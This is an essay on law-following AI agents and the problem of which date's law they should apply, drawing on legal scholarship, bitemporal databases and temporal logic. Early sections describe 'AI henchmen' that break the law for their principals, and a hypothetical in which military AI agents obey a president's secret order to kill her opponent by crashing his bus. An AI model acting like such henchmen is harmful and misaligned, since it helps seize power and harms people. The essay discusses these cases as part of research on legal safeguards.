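# Which date's law should an AI apply? Legality at the time of action and at the time of evaluation

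## Background: law-following AI and the dates that matter

A law-following AI is an AI agent designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means, whatever its principal wants. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts, such as a café owner, a company or a ministry. Because laws change, an instruction to obey the law is incomplete unless it specifies which date's law applies. The law in force when the agent acts may differ from the law a court applies two years later, and a later government may make a third law about the same events. Legal systems have long had rules for such conflicts, but those rules were made for people.

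### The proposal and the case for it

Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI sketched the idea of law-following AI in online posts in 2022. The full argument, *Law-Following AI* by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, appeared in the Fordham Law Review in 2025. *Law-Following AI* considers agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Such agents could also commit fraud, extortion and many other wrongs. Current law puts no duties on the agents themselves, so "illegal" here means, roughly, illegal if a human had done the same thing in the same situation. The paper proposes that legislatures impose duties on AI agents by making them "legal actors", even if they hold no rights.

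O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AIs with what they call AI henchmen, which are loyal to their principal and break the law whenever that serves the principal's interests. A henchman would still obey many laws, because breaking them would hurt the principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because he would lose his cargo in a traffic stop. They compare the henchman to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares only about the consequences that knowing the law lets him predict. A law-following AI would behave more like a person who accepts a legal rule as a reason for acting, whether or not anyone is watching. O'Keefe and colleagues still expect people to buy henchmen, because every legal constraint makes the principal's goals harder to achieve.

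AI agents need some constraint beyond their principals' instructions, because developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will do what its principal intends, and a perfectly obedient agent would help a criminal as readily as anyone else. The case for using the law rather than a developer's code of ethics is that the code reflects the values of a small group of people, whereas statutes in a democracy are passed by elected bodies. The law also has recognised sources (constitutions, statutes, case law) and courts that settle disputes about its meaning. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the wider field, makes a similar case and treats legal compliance as a lower bound on good conduct.

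The proposal has acknowledged limits. It is far more concerned with murder and constitutional rights than with jaywalking, and it would let an agent take some legal risk. More than forty scholars discussed it in Cambridge in August 2025, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records several objections. One is that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of. Another is that talk of an agent's duties may draw attention away from the company that built it. Some participants thought that ordinary liability could discipline private firms well enough, but few of them disputed that liability will deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

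### Why government agents matter most

A human official who abuses power risks prosecution, a lawsuit or the loss of a career, but an AI agent faces none of these. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss the case of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner, whose eyesight is permanently damaged as a result. Under American federal law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf. If an AI agent did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because the statute allows suits only against a "person". The state is immune from suit, and with no liable warden it would have no damages to reimburse. A claim against the medical staff would also fail because they acted on a forged note, so the prisoner would have nobody to sue.

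The larger worry is that AI agents could help someone seize power. A leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom may refuse, whereas AI henchmen would obey. In a scenario the authors set in 2032, a President Palmer secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her election opponent, and the agents hack his campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. The authors point out that even if the courts held Palmer immune from prosecution, the order would still be unlawful, because immunity protects her from punishment but doesn't make the act legal. Since she may never be punished, the safeguard has to be an agent that refuses the order.

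A government could instead keep AI agents out of such posts. The authors do not rule this out, but they doubt that a ban would last, because agents benefit citizens, officials may need trusted AI systems to oversee untrusted ones, and rival states may adopt agents first.

### Five dates

Suppose a city council votes to require a noise survey with every application for a café terrace. A café owner's AI agent files an application in the same year. Five dates affect whether the agent has acted legally, or whether it can know if it has.

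| Date | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | The lawmaker adopts the rule | 10 March |
| Effective date | The rule begins to bind | 1 July |
| Action date | Someone does the act in question | 15 June, when the agent files |
| Evaluation date | The day from which someone judges the act's legality | 20 September, when an inspector opens the file |
| Training cutoff | The data from which the model learned come to an end | January, before the vote |

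A rule is in force once the lawmaker has enacted it and its effective date has come, unless it has been repealed, suspended or annulled. On 15 June the survey rule has been enacted but is not yet in force, so the agent may file without a survey. By 2 July the rule is in force and the filing needs a survey. An agent that relies on what it learned by January would file without one on both dates, which is right in June only by luck and wrong in July. An agent that finds the council's vote but overlooks the effective date would make the owner pay for a survey in June, before the law requires one.

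The inspector in September will normally apply the rule that was in force in June, unless the council has made the new rule retroactive, meaning it also changes the legal status of earlier acts. A prospective change governs only later acts.

Real statutes pass through the same stages. In 2025 O'Keefe and colleagues cited New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most capable AI models, as a bill introduced that March. Kolt and colleagues already count it among state laws. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. If a model's training data stop in April 2025, they include the act only as a bill.

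### Acting, predicting and assessing

People put the question "is this legal?" to an agent for different purposes, and the dates line up differently each time.

When the café's agent files the application, the action date and the evaluation date are the same day. The agent has to decide how to act based on what it can find out at that moment, and it cannot wait for a court to rule.

Suppose next that a neighbour threatens to sue over the terrace, and the owner wants to know the risk. The agent must now predict how a judge will evaluate the act at some future date, perhaps next spring, when the council may have changed the rule again. To work out which version the judge will apply to a June filing, the agent should look for a transitional provision, a clause that specifies which acts and cases the old law still governs. It must also allow for the judge making a mistake. An estimated 40 per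 cent chance of losing is useful to the owner, but it does not measure how illegal the filing was.

A year later the owner's accountant has an agent audit last year's filings. The action dates are in the past and the evaluation date is the day of the audit, so the agent may need a version of the rule that the council has since replaced. If it uses the rule on the council's current website, it will report a breach for every application from before July that lacks a survey. All of those reports will be wrong unless the change was retroactive.

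The purposes can also overlap. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could decide how to act by predicting what a court would hold, in which case its present decision would depend partly on a future evaluation date.

### What the literature says about legal change

O'Keefe and colleagues list tracking relevant changes in the law among the core tasks of a law-following AI agent, along with finding the applicable laws, reasoning about them and consulting lawyers in hard cases. Older scholarship imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, where each rule would stay the same until someone rewrote it. A language model can read a new statute in ordinary English on the day it appears, if it checks for new law.

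The argument depends largely on that proviso. The paper cites LegalBench, a 2023 set of legal reasoning tests, on which GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, while language models recalled the rules themselves correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. Those models are long out of date, and the workshop report of O'Keefe and colleagues puts GPT-5 almost twenty percentage points above GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark. Still, outdated rules cause errors at the recall step, and an overall score does not show whether a model can tell a current rule from a repealed one.

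Kolt and colleagues count the law's capacity to change among its attractions as an alignment target. When legislatures amend or repeal laws and courts reinterpret them, the target is updated "automatically", without a company having to revise its own code of conduct. The AI system is not updated with it, because its trained parameters stay as they were when training ended. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that it is a challenge to ensure that systems take in frequent and possibly substantial changes, and they add that developers will have to keep both the legal materials and the compliance tests up to date. If the law on a question changes between 2024 and 2026, a test graded with a 2024 answer key will count the correct 2026 answer as an error.

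They do not discuss a further difficulty. Automatic updating suits an agent that is about to act, because it needs the present law. But the accountant's auditing agent needs last year's law, and it can't find the old rule if an update has overwritten it.

The literature barely addresses which date's law an AI should apply. Kolt and colleagues list the decisions a designer must make before aligning a system with legal rules: jurisdiction, areas of law, method of interpretation, level of assurance and means of enforcement. They discuss jurisdiction at some length, since the agent, its servers, its developer and the people it affects may be in different countries, but they don't list time as a separate decision. O'Keefe and colleagues close with ten research questions, including which laws an agent should follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break them, but none is about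 which date's law to use.

AI companies' own descriptions of how their models should behave are no more specific in the passages on law that these scholars quote. The May 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude told the model to prefer the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 required models to comply with "applicable laws" and forbade them to engage in illegal activity. Neither passage specifies a date. "Applicable" might mean the law in force at the time of action, which is surely the natural reading for a model about to act, but the word doesn't indicate which date's law a model should use to judge last year's conduct. Anthropic replaced its text in January 2026. According to Kolt and colleagues, the original borrowed from legal and quasi-legal documents such as the Universal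 Declaration of Human Rights, and the revised version does not.

### When the government writes the law

Applying the wrong date's law to a café terrace costs somebody a fee or a survey. The stakes are higher when the principal is a government that can change the law it is supposed to obey. In the Palmer scenario, the bus leaves the bridge on a Tuesday. If her party also controlled the legislature, a statute taking effect on the Monday before could purport to authorise the killing, or one passed on the Thursday after could declare it lawful retroactively. The German government did the latter on 3 July 1934, when it enacted a one-article law declaring the political killings of the preceding days lawful as self-defence of the state.

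An agent that applies the law in force on Tuesday must consider Monday's statute, and whether the constitution and the law of war leave that statute any effect. It can ignore Thursday's statute, which does not exist yet. If the agent instead goes by what a court will eventually decide, Thursday's statute counts as soon as the agent can foresee it, so a believable promise to excuse an act later works as permission. An agent might also consider how a successor regime, meaning a government that replaces Palmer's, would judge acts done under her laws. That could give it a reason to refuse, but it could also lead it to disobey valid laws based on a guess about who will govern next.

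The argument from legitimacy is also weakest when a government excuses its own violence. Kolt and colleagues base the law's authority on democratic institutions and legitimate procedure, but a government can follow every formal step of enactment and still pass such a law. Human officials would have to be persuaded separately to follow the new rule, and some would resist, whereas agents that update automatically could all adopt it at once. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law as well as act under it. A government could then use the same system to carry out an operation and to draft the statute that excuses it.

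## The law of one day as seen from another

An inspector who concludes in 2026 that a café broke the law in 2024 is using both an action date (2024) and an evaluation date (2026), whether or not she mentions them. Someone deciding what to do right now also uses both, but they are the same date.

L(a | e) denotes the law governing action date a, as it stands on evaluation date e. The bar means "as seen from" and does not denote conditional probability. For example, L(2024 | 2026) is the law for 2024 as seen from 2026.

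The legal answer for a fixed action date can change, as in an invented example from Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision*. A legislature grants people who were unemployed from 1980 to 1983 a tax exemption for the years 1984 to 1986. New authorities revoke it for 1985 and 1986, then restore it for 1985 after an agreement with the unions. Later the legislature decides that there is no exemption for either year. A qualifying taxpayer is therefore exempt for 1985, then not exempt, then exempt again, and finally not exempt, although nothing about the taxpayer has changed.

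The action date can also be in the future. Tamargo and colleagues imagine a city that requires every taxi licensed since 2015 to be yellow and a couple of years later adopts a rule that taxis licensed from 2018 must be black. An owner planning in 2016 to license a taxi in 2018 would have looked up L(2018 | 2016) and found that it had to be yellow. That was a correct statement of the law as it stood in 2016, but if she had relied on it, her taxi would have been the wrong colour in 2018.

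### Four things that can happen on day 20

Suppose a country has long banned gas heaters on café terraces. On day 1 a new statute replaces the ban with a permission. On day 10 a café owner's AI agent relies on the statute and has heaters installed. On day 20 one of four things happens:

- Parliament repeals the permission and restores the ban from day 20 onwards.
- Parliament does the same, but backdates the repeal to day 5.
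- A court annuls the statute from the start (ex tunc). Since the statute was also what ended the old ban, the ban counts as never having lapsed.
- A court annuls the statute for the future only (ex nunc).

In the two repeals, parliament has to restore the ban expressly, because in many legal systems repealing a statute does not by itself bring back what that statute abolished. Legal doctrine on which kind of annulment a court may choose differs between countries. The table gives the installation's status on day 10, first as seen on that day and then as seen on day 30.

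| Event on day 20 | L(10 \| 10) | L(10 \| 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal for the future | Permitted | Permitted |
| Repeal backdated to day 5 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Annulment from the start | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Annulment for the future only | Permitted | Permitted |

The middle column is the same throughout because nothing that happens on day 20 can change how the law stood on day 10. A backdated repeal changes L(10 | 30) but not L(10 | 10). If the owner says the heaters were legal when the agent installed them, and an official says they were illegal, both may be right because they are talking about different snapshots.

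The backdated repeal and the annulment from the start give the same results for day 10, but they differ for earlier days. If the agent had installed the heaters on day 3, the backdated repeal would not have affected them, since it reaches back only to day 5, but annulment from the start would have made that installation illegal too. The table also does not give the law for new heaters on day 30. After an annulment for the future only, whether the old ban returns depends on the legal system, but the installation of day 10 remains permitted either way.

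### Storing both dates

Database engineers usually handle this by distinguishing valid time, the period in which something holds in the world, from transaction time, the period in which the database records it as holding. A bitemporal record stores both. For legal databases, *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) treats valid time as when a norm produces legal effect and transaction time as when the official system recorded it.

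Here is what such a record would hold after the repeal backdated to day 5, leaving out the entries for the time before day 1.

| Rule | Governs from | Governs until | On record from | On record until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaters permitted | Day 1 | Open | Day 1 | Day 20 |
| Heaters permitted | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 20 | Open |
| Heaters banned | Day 5 | Open | Day 20 | Open |

On day 20 the clerk closes the original entry and adds two new ones, but deletes nothing. To find L(10 | 10), a program uses what was on record on day 10, which is only the original, open-ended permission. To find L(10 | 30), it uses what is on record on day 30, when the permission ends on day 5 and a ban begins then, so day 10 falls under the ban.

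Many archives of legislation keep old versions of each statute but only one timeline. After the backdated repeal, such an archive would show a ban for day 10 and no record that the permission had been in force that day. The café owner could not use it to prove that her agent had read the law correctly.

Transaction time is only a proxy for the evaluation date. If parliament adopts the repeal on day 20 and the clerk enters it on day 23, a query run on day 21 returns a permission that parliament has already withdrawn. Later corrections to the official record cause the same problem. A reliable record therefore stores both the date each change became law and the date it was entered.

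Valid time may need subdividing too. Italy enacted its 2018 budget law on 23 December 2017, and it came into force on 1 January 2018. Tamargo and colleagues point out that one of its paragraphs applied only from 1 January 2019, while certain tax effects under another covered cases since December 2017. No single date fits the whole law. The European Legislation Identifier, a metadata standard, has separate fields for entry into force and applicability.

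Filling in such a record takes work because an amending statute usually contains only the new wording. To recover the text as it stood on a past date, someone has to apply every amendment up to that date in order. De Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, uses the list of social rights in Article 6 of the Brazilian constitution as a test. The list dates from 1988 and gained housing in 2000, food in 2010, transport in 2015 and a basic-income provision in 2021. If a user asks whether there was a constitutional right to housing in 1999, the correct answer is no. Many AI tools look up legal passages by how closely their wording resembles the question. Successive versions of Article 6 share most of their words, so this method cannot reliably pick out the 1999 version. De Martim argues from legal theory and worked examples like this one, and does not include a measured comparison of existing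 tools.

### When the text stays the same and its meaning changes

A complete archive of legal texts can still give the wrong law. The Brazilian constitution's clause on the presumption of innocence (Article 5, item LVII) has kept its wording since 1988, but the courts have repeatedly changed their position on whether the state may imprison a defendant after a conviction at second instance, before the judgment is final. As de Martim recounts, they allowed it in 1991, required a final judgment in 2009, dropped that requirement in 2016, and restored it in three joined cases in 2019. In 2024 the Federal Supreme Court allowed immediate imprisonment after jury verdicts, on the basis of a different clause. An archive of texts returns the same wording for 2010 and 2017, although the law on this question was opposite in those two years.

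De Martim's remedy is to enter a binding ruling as an event, like an amendment. The ruling changes the operative meaning of a clause but not its text. This works well enough when the two dates coincide. In 2017 the state could imprison a defendant after second instance, so L(2017 | 2017) allows it. L(2017 | 2020) is harder, because it depends on whether the 2019 ruling changed the law from then on or declared what the clause had always meant. Whoever enters the ruling in the database has to give it a starting date, and choosing that date is a legal judgment that the unchanged text doesn't settle.

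Tacit repeal raises a similar difficulty. A new statute may be incompatible with an old one without mentioning it, and lawyers may disagree about whether the old one is still in force. De Martim recommends that a system either rely on an authoritative decision or flag the point for a human, and never infer the repeal silently. The value of L(a | e) can therefore be disputed even when every date in the record is correct.

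### A logic with two timelines

A bitemporal record returns rules, but someone still has to work out what follows from them. Governatori and Rotolo present a logic for doing this in *Changing legal systems* (2010). They first set it out in a two-part paper in 2008.

In the first part, Governatori and Rotolo tried to do without dates. They began with belief revision, the theory of how to add statements to a set of beliefs, or withdraw them, while keeping the set consistent. Its standard methods work on conclusions, which leads to absurd results in law. Suppose people with high incomes pay the top rate of tax, and Nino has a high income. If a program withdraws the statement that Nino has a high income and then rebuilds the rules from the remaining conclusions, it gets a rule that everyone pays the top rate. Deleting the rule itself works better for annulment, but it also removes effects that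 an ordinary repeal should leave in place. Retroactive changes were worse still, because the program has to go back and alter an earlier state of the law, which leaves it with two versions of the same past day. Rotolo (2010) later softened this verdict in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, saying that under some restrictions, methods that revise the rules rather than the conclusions can capture significant aspects of repeal and annulment.

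The solution was to give the law two timelines. The logic treats a legal system as a series of versions, LS(1), LS(2) and so on, one for each day, and each version has its own timeline. A retroactive statute enacted on day 20 leaves LS(10) unchanged but changes the entry for day 10 in LS(20). In the notation used here, e selects the version and a selects the point on its timeline.

The underlying system is defeasible logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. It consists of facts, rules and a ranking that determines which rule prevails in a conflict. A conclusion holds if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it loses to a stronger one. If two rules conflict and neither outranks the other, neither conclusion follows. The ranking can change over time. In January 2007 the authorities in South East Queensland banned garden watering in general but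 allowed odd-numbered houses to water on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. For those houses, the exception outranks the ban on a Tuesday, but the ranking is reversed on a Monday.

In the second part of the paper, Governatori and Rotolo add dates. Every fact and conclusion carries the time at which it holds and a label marking it as transient or persistent. A transient item holds only at that time, while a persistent one, such as an obligation, continues to hold until something ends it. Every rule carries the time at which it is in force and the version of the legal system in which it appears. The expression r¹⁰@30 thus denotes the content of rule r for day 10 in the version of day 30. Applying this to all the rules gives L(10 | 30).

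To answer a question, the program first collects everything in the version for the evaluation date, including rules carried over from earlier versions. It then keeps only the rules in force on the date the question is about. Finally, it checks whether the facts satisfy the conditions of those rules and whether any stronger rule overrides them.

One of their examples concerns a tax rule in force from 1 January. If a person's taxable income for the previous year exceeds $100,000 by 31 January, the top rate, computed on 28 February, is 50 per cent. A last salary payment on 4 January takes an employee over the threshold, and she lodges her return on 20 January. The rule has not changed since 1 January, so viewed from 20 January her rate is 50 per cent. On 15 February the legislature changes the rate to 30 per cent. Had she lodged after that date, she would pay 30 per cent. An official who examines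 her January return on 20 February uses the February version of the law but looks at 20 January on its timeline. The rate there is still 50 per cent, because the new rate is in force only from 15 February.

The logic also represents the act of changing the law, using meta-rules, which are rules whose conclusion is another rule. A repealing statute becomes a meta-rule concluding that, from a certain day, the old rule has new content or none. As with any other conclusion, a stronger one can override it, for example when a constitutional provision bars parliament from making the change.

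### Why repeal and annulment need different operations

Governatori and Rotolo represent repeal by replacing a rule with what they call a void rule, which stays in the system but has no consequences. They represent annulment with an empty rule, which means that the system contains no such rule at the dates concerned. A defeasible conclusion can carry over from one version of the law to the next only if the rule behind it still exists in the next version, so conclusions that followed from a rule while it was in force can survive its repeal but lose their support if it is annulled.

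Tamargo and colleagues apply this to an Italian statute, Act 124 of July 2008, which suspended criminal proceedings against the Prime Minister and three other senior office-holders during their terms. Under the Italian penal code, the limitation period stops running while a statute suspends the proceedings, and the crime lapses when the period runs out. In their hypothetical case, a Prime Minister is accused of taking bribes at the beginning of 2006. If parliament repeals the act on 1 January 2011, the suspension from 2008 to 2011 still counts, so only two and a half years of the limitation period have passed. If the Constitutional Court annuls the act on the same day, the period is treated as having run since 2006, so five years have passed. On this model, annulling the act that shielded the Prime Minister would bring him closer to escaping prosecution than repealing it would.

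In the formal version, the repeal makes the act void from 2011, and the annulment makes it empty from 2008. Both changes are recorded in the 2011 version of the law, so under the 2009 version the proceedings were suspended whether the act was later repealed or annulled.

Removing the annulled rule is not enough, though, because other rules may have built on its results. Governatori and Rotolo show this with four abstract rules, which the café can illustrate:

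1. Under the new statute, a café with a terrace may use gas heaters.
2. A café that may use heaters and has insurance receives a winter licence.
3. A café with a winter licence may leave its furniture outside overnight.
4. A café on a pedestrian street may leave its furniture outside overnight.

The café has a terrace and insurance, and it is on a pedestrian street. A court now annuls rule 1 from the start. The café loses the right to use heaters, because no rule supports it any longer. But the winter licence would survive, because rule 2 is still valid and the café met its conditions when it obtained the licence. To prevent this, the logic marks the right to use heaters as annulled and adds a copy of rule 2 that passes the mark on to the licence, so the licence is annulled too. A copy of rule 3 would pass the mark on to the permission to leave furniture outside overnight, but rule 4 supports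 that permission independently and outranks the copy, so the furniture can stay outside. If parliament had repealed rule 1 only for the future, the logic would not need to trace these effects, and the café would keep its licence.

A backdated repeal lies somewhere in between. Governatori and Rotolo imagine a 2006 rule under which anyone earning less than €5,000 a year counts as needy, and needy people may live in council housing free of charge. In 2007 the legislature retroactively repeals the rule, lowers the threshold to €3,000 and makes needy people eligible for medical aid. Under an annulment, a tenant earning €4,000 would lose his free housing. After a repeal, jurists may argue that he keeps it but does not count as needy in 2007, because otherwise he would get medical aid under a threshold that no longer exists. Jurists could also argue for keeping other combinations of past conclusions,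 and the logic can represent several of these without determining which is correct.

In the heater table, the entry "forbidden" after the backdated repeal is therefore right only if parliament meant the repeal to apply to heaters already installed. A transitional provision exempting heaters bought in good faith would change the entry to "permitted".

### Which snapshot to act on

After a backdated repeal, the question "Was it legal to install the heaters?" has no single answer. These tools can make it exact by specifying either L(10 | 10) or L(10 | 30), each of which has one answer, provided that lawyers have settled what the repeal or the annulment was meant to do. A developer who writes "obey the law" into an AI agent's instructions could use the notation to say which of the two they mean.

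The choice of which date's law to apply has to come from outside this work. Governatori and Rotolo modelled how legal systems change, and de Martim limits his framework to identifying which norms apply and in what state, leaving judgment to its users. Using their work to direct a law-following AI applies it to a task it was not built for.

On day 10 the café's agent can look up L(10 | 10), but the event that will fix L(10 | 30) is still ten days away. Running each of the four futures through the logic would show that two leave the installation permitted and two make it forbidden, but not how likely each one is or whether the likelihood should matter. One developer might build an agent that installs the heaters because the law of the day permits them, and another might build one that refuses because it predicts an annulment. Both agents could use the same database and the same logic without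 error. The two designs differ on whether a decision that no parliament or court has yet made can count against an act today.

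## Acting under the law in force

The law in force when someone acts usually determines whether the act is legal. Lawyers call this rule *tempus regit actum*, "time governs the act". Under this rule, a later decision does not count against an act today, so an agent deciding what to do should act on L(today | today).

Lawyers use the rule mainly to assess past events. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) write that because legislatures amend statutes so often, an AI system helping to decide court cases would have to apply the version in force when the events occurred, after checking for transitional provisions and retroactive effect. Using the rule to guide an agent's next action is a small extension. If a judge in 2028 will assess a 2026 filing under the law of 2026, an agent that follows that law in 2026 is using the same standard as the judge. Many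 criminal courts make an exception for a later, milder penalty, but that affects the punishment and not what the agent should have done.

### The argument from guidance

There is also an argument for the rule that does not depend on what judges will do:

1. Law must be able to guide conduct.
2. Only law that exists, and that people can find out about, can guide conduct.
3. So the law in force is what anyone can ask an agent to follow.

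The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a well-known version of the reasoning for acting under the law in force. His book *The Morality of Law* (1964) tells the story of Rex, an inept king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists among these failures keeping the rules from the people who must observe them, changing the rules so often that nobody can act by them, and "the abuse of retroactive legislation". Rex's subjects cannot obey a rule before he makes it.

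*Declaring Law* (2025) explains that Fuller thought rules had to meet such conditions to count as law at all. The philosopher Joseph Raz required less. In a passage quoted in *A Conversation on the Rule of Law* (2025), he wrote that law "must be capable of guiding behaviour, however inefficiently", but he also thought that a legal system could violate the rule of law radically and systematically and still be a legal system. If Raz is right, a country can have several valid retroactive statutes, and its courts will apply them. The argument from guidance shows only that nobody could have followed those statutes when they acted, which is enough to support a rule about how to act.

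Both philosophers were writing about people. Raz values guidance partly because it lets people plan their lives, and an AI agent may have no life to plan. But the argument requires only an agent that can read a rule and act on it, which a law-following AI is meant to do.

### What counts as knowable

People sometimes act on laws that do not exist yet. A café owner who hears that the council will probably ban gas heaters may buy electric ones. She is acting on a forecast, which she has no duty to follow, so she would break no rule if she bought gas heaters and the ban never came.

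The law an agent "can find out about" should include more than the law it already knows. If the council published a rule yesterday, an agent can look it up, even if its training data ended a year ago. A secret rule is different. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* states that a law is not valid until it has been officially enacted and published, and it counts non-retroactivity from that date. The passage is about offences and penalties, but the principle could extend to permissions. If an official shows a government's AI agent an unpublished decree that allows it to open citizens' letters, the agent should still treat the letters as protected.

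Customary international law is hard to know for a different reason. It grows out of what states do and accept as binding, so it has no date of enactment. In November 1965 the United Kingdom detached the Chagos Archipelago from its colony of Mauritius, which became independent in 1968 without the islands. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that the detachment had been unlawful when it took place, because the right of peoples to self-determination had become customary law in 1960. *Revisiting the Doctrine of Intertemporal Law* (Wheatley, 2020) points out that no international lawyer in 1960 would have agreed that the right was already customary law, and that the court supported its conclusion with a United Nations declaration from 1970.

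Wheatley nevertheless defends the court, arguing that with hindsight it could see evidence that had built up since the 1960s. He accepts that the detachment was unlawful at the time and that a court in the late 1960s would still have found it lawful. On his account, L(1965 | 1965) and L(1965 | 2019) differ even though nobody passed a retroactive statute. An AI agent advising the British government in 1965 could have known only L(1965 | 1965), and could fairly be faulted only for misreading the evidence available that year.

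### Fair notice for an agent that fears nothing

Courts usually object to retroactive punishment on grounds of fairness. The Australian Law Reform Commission quotes Justice Bell, who wrote in *PGA v R* that people should be able to know the law so that they can avoid criminal punishment. This reason does not fit an AI agent well. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues notes that an agent built only to carry out its principal's intentions would not fear prison by default. Such an agent would therefore have no grounds to object that a retroactive law is unfair to it.

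Retroactive rules can still be unfair to the people around an agent. Suppose the council backdates its survey rule to 1 June, making the café's filing of 15 June illegal. The agent loses nothing, but the owner pays a fine, and a builder who took on staff for the terrace may lose the job. Fair notice protects these people even when an agent made every decision, so a legislature is not free to make retroactive rules for AI agents, even if agents do not suffer.

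Notice still matters for the agent itself, but for a practical reason. An agent that has no notice of a law cannot comply with it, however strongly its developers have trained it to obey the law.

### Does a good forecaster need less notice?

The English jurist William Blackstone argued in 1765 that it is cruel to punish someone under a law passed after they acted, because it is "impossible that the party could foresee" the change (quoted by the Australian Law Reform Commission) and the person therefore had no cause to abstain. But an agent that is 90 per cent sure of a retroactive ban can foresee it, so by Blackstone's reasoning it may have cause to abstain.

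Another reason for the rule does not depend on foresight. Kahan, in *Some Realism About Retroactive Criminal Lawmaking*, describes two usual justifications for the ban on retroactive crimes. One is fair notice, and the other is that officials should not be able to punish conduct that they consider criminal but no existing law prohibits. Suppose a mayor wants to ban café terraces but does not have the votes. If agents obeyed laws as soon as they expected them, she could get the effect of a ban without passing one, because agents across the city would withdraw their applications once she announced that a backdated ban was coming. Raz later wrote that the doctrine of the rule of law had been "inadequately identified" and that perhaps "only part of it was stated", a remark that Kristjánsson places at the head of his article, *The Governing Idea of the Rule of Law*. Limits on officials may well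 be a part that an account based on guidance alone leaves out.

An agent may also need less notice because it can read a 300-page statute within minutes of publication, whereas a café owner might need weeks. But people would still need time between publication and the effective date to buy equipment, train staff and renegotiate contracts, even if lawmakers were tempted to shorten that gap because agents did most of the compliance work. Fuller's complaint about constant change would also still apply, because waiters could not follow a terrace rule that changed every day, although an agent could.

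### When "in force" is unclear

The argument from guidance has a gap, because its premises alone would let the council ask an agent to follow a rule before it takes effect. The council adopts the survey rule on 10 March, and anyone can read it in May, but it takes effect on 1 July. The effective date rules out applying it earlier. The council decided both what cafés must do and when they must start, so an agent that demands a survey in May is not following the council's decision more faithfully than one that waits. The agent can still use the rule for planning in May, since L(1 July | 1 May) already includes it.

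One statute can have several effective dates, as the Italian budget law did, so an agent has to find the effective date of the provision it relies on. Linna and Linna list such staggered transition periods as one of the difficulties for AI.

The hour of an act can affect which date's law applies. Suppose an agent running on a server in California files a document with a New York office at 10 p.m. on 30 June, California time, when it is already 1 July in New York. An American federal statute measures the time of an act by the zone in which the act is performed. That rule is easy to apply to a person filing at a counter, but it is less clear whether an agent performs the filing where its server is or where the document arrives. The cautious solution is to meet both days' requirements, if possible.

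Pending applications raise a different problem. The café's agent files on 15 June, but the official decides on 20 August. *Tempus regit actum* does not settle which rule applies, because either the filing or the decision could be the relevant act. A transitional provision might state that the old rule governs every application filed before 1 July. Without one, the agent must rely on general principles, which vary by jurisdiction. According to *Presumed Application*, Canadian law has no presumption against applying new legislation immediately, but a separate presumption protects vested rights. An owner who already holds a licence would have a better claim to that protection than one who has only applied. If a survey is cheap, the agent could offer to supply one and avoid the dispute.

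A new law can also attach a duty to an earlier event. In September the council might impose a levy on every terrace licensed since January, payable by the end of October. Although the licence was issued earlier, the duty to pay exists in October, so an agent acting on the law in force must pay, though the levy may be unfair. If the agent reasoned that no payment was due because the levy did not exist when the owner got her licence, it would be using the wrong action date.

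### The Island of Palmas

The most famous case about an old right under new law concerns the Island of Palmas, a small island between the Philippines and what was then the Dutch East Indies. The Swiss jurist Max Huber decided it as sole arbitrator in 1928, in an award recorded by the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Spain had ceded the Philippines to the United States in 1898, and the United States claimed that the cession included the island. Its claim rested on Spain's discovery of the island. A Spanish expedition apparently saw it in October 1526, but there is no record that anyone landed. The Netherlands relied on its long exercise of authority there.

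Both governments agreed that a legal event is governed by the law of its time, so sixteenth-century law determined what the discovery had achieved. Huber assumed, for the sake of argument, that merely seeing new land had once been enough to acquire it, which was the view most favourable to the Americans. He then asked whether Spain still had sovereignty in 1898. In his view, the principle that a right must be created under the law of its day also means that the right must meet the conditions of later law to continue. By the nineteenth century, international law required effective occupation, and nobody could show that Spain had ever governed the island. Huber awarded it to the Netherlands.

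In this report's notation, Huber needed two snapshots with the same evaluation date. He needed L(1526 | 1928) to decide what rights the discovery had created, and L(1898 | 1928) to decide whether Spain still had any to cede.

International lawyers generally accept the first half of this reasoning but have argued about the second half ever since. Wheatley reports that Hersch Lauterpacht considered the second half a clear departure from earlier opinion, while Rosalyn Higgins thought Huber meant it only for territory. Huber also never explained how Spain had lost the title he assumed it once had. Wheatley accepts a modest version, under which new rules can set conditions for keeping an old right.

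That modest version is useful for an agent on a months-long task. Suppose the café's agent obtains a licence for gas heaters in April and switches them on every evening. From 1 July, a new by-law requires a flame guard on every heater in use. The by-law does not undo the grant of the licence, but switching the heaters on each evening is a new use of the licence, so from 1 July it must meet the new condition. An agent that reasoned that the heaters were legal in July because it had obtained a valid licence in April would be making the same argument the United States made about Palmas.

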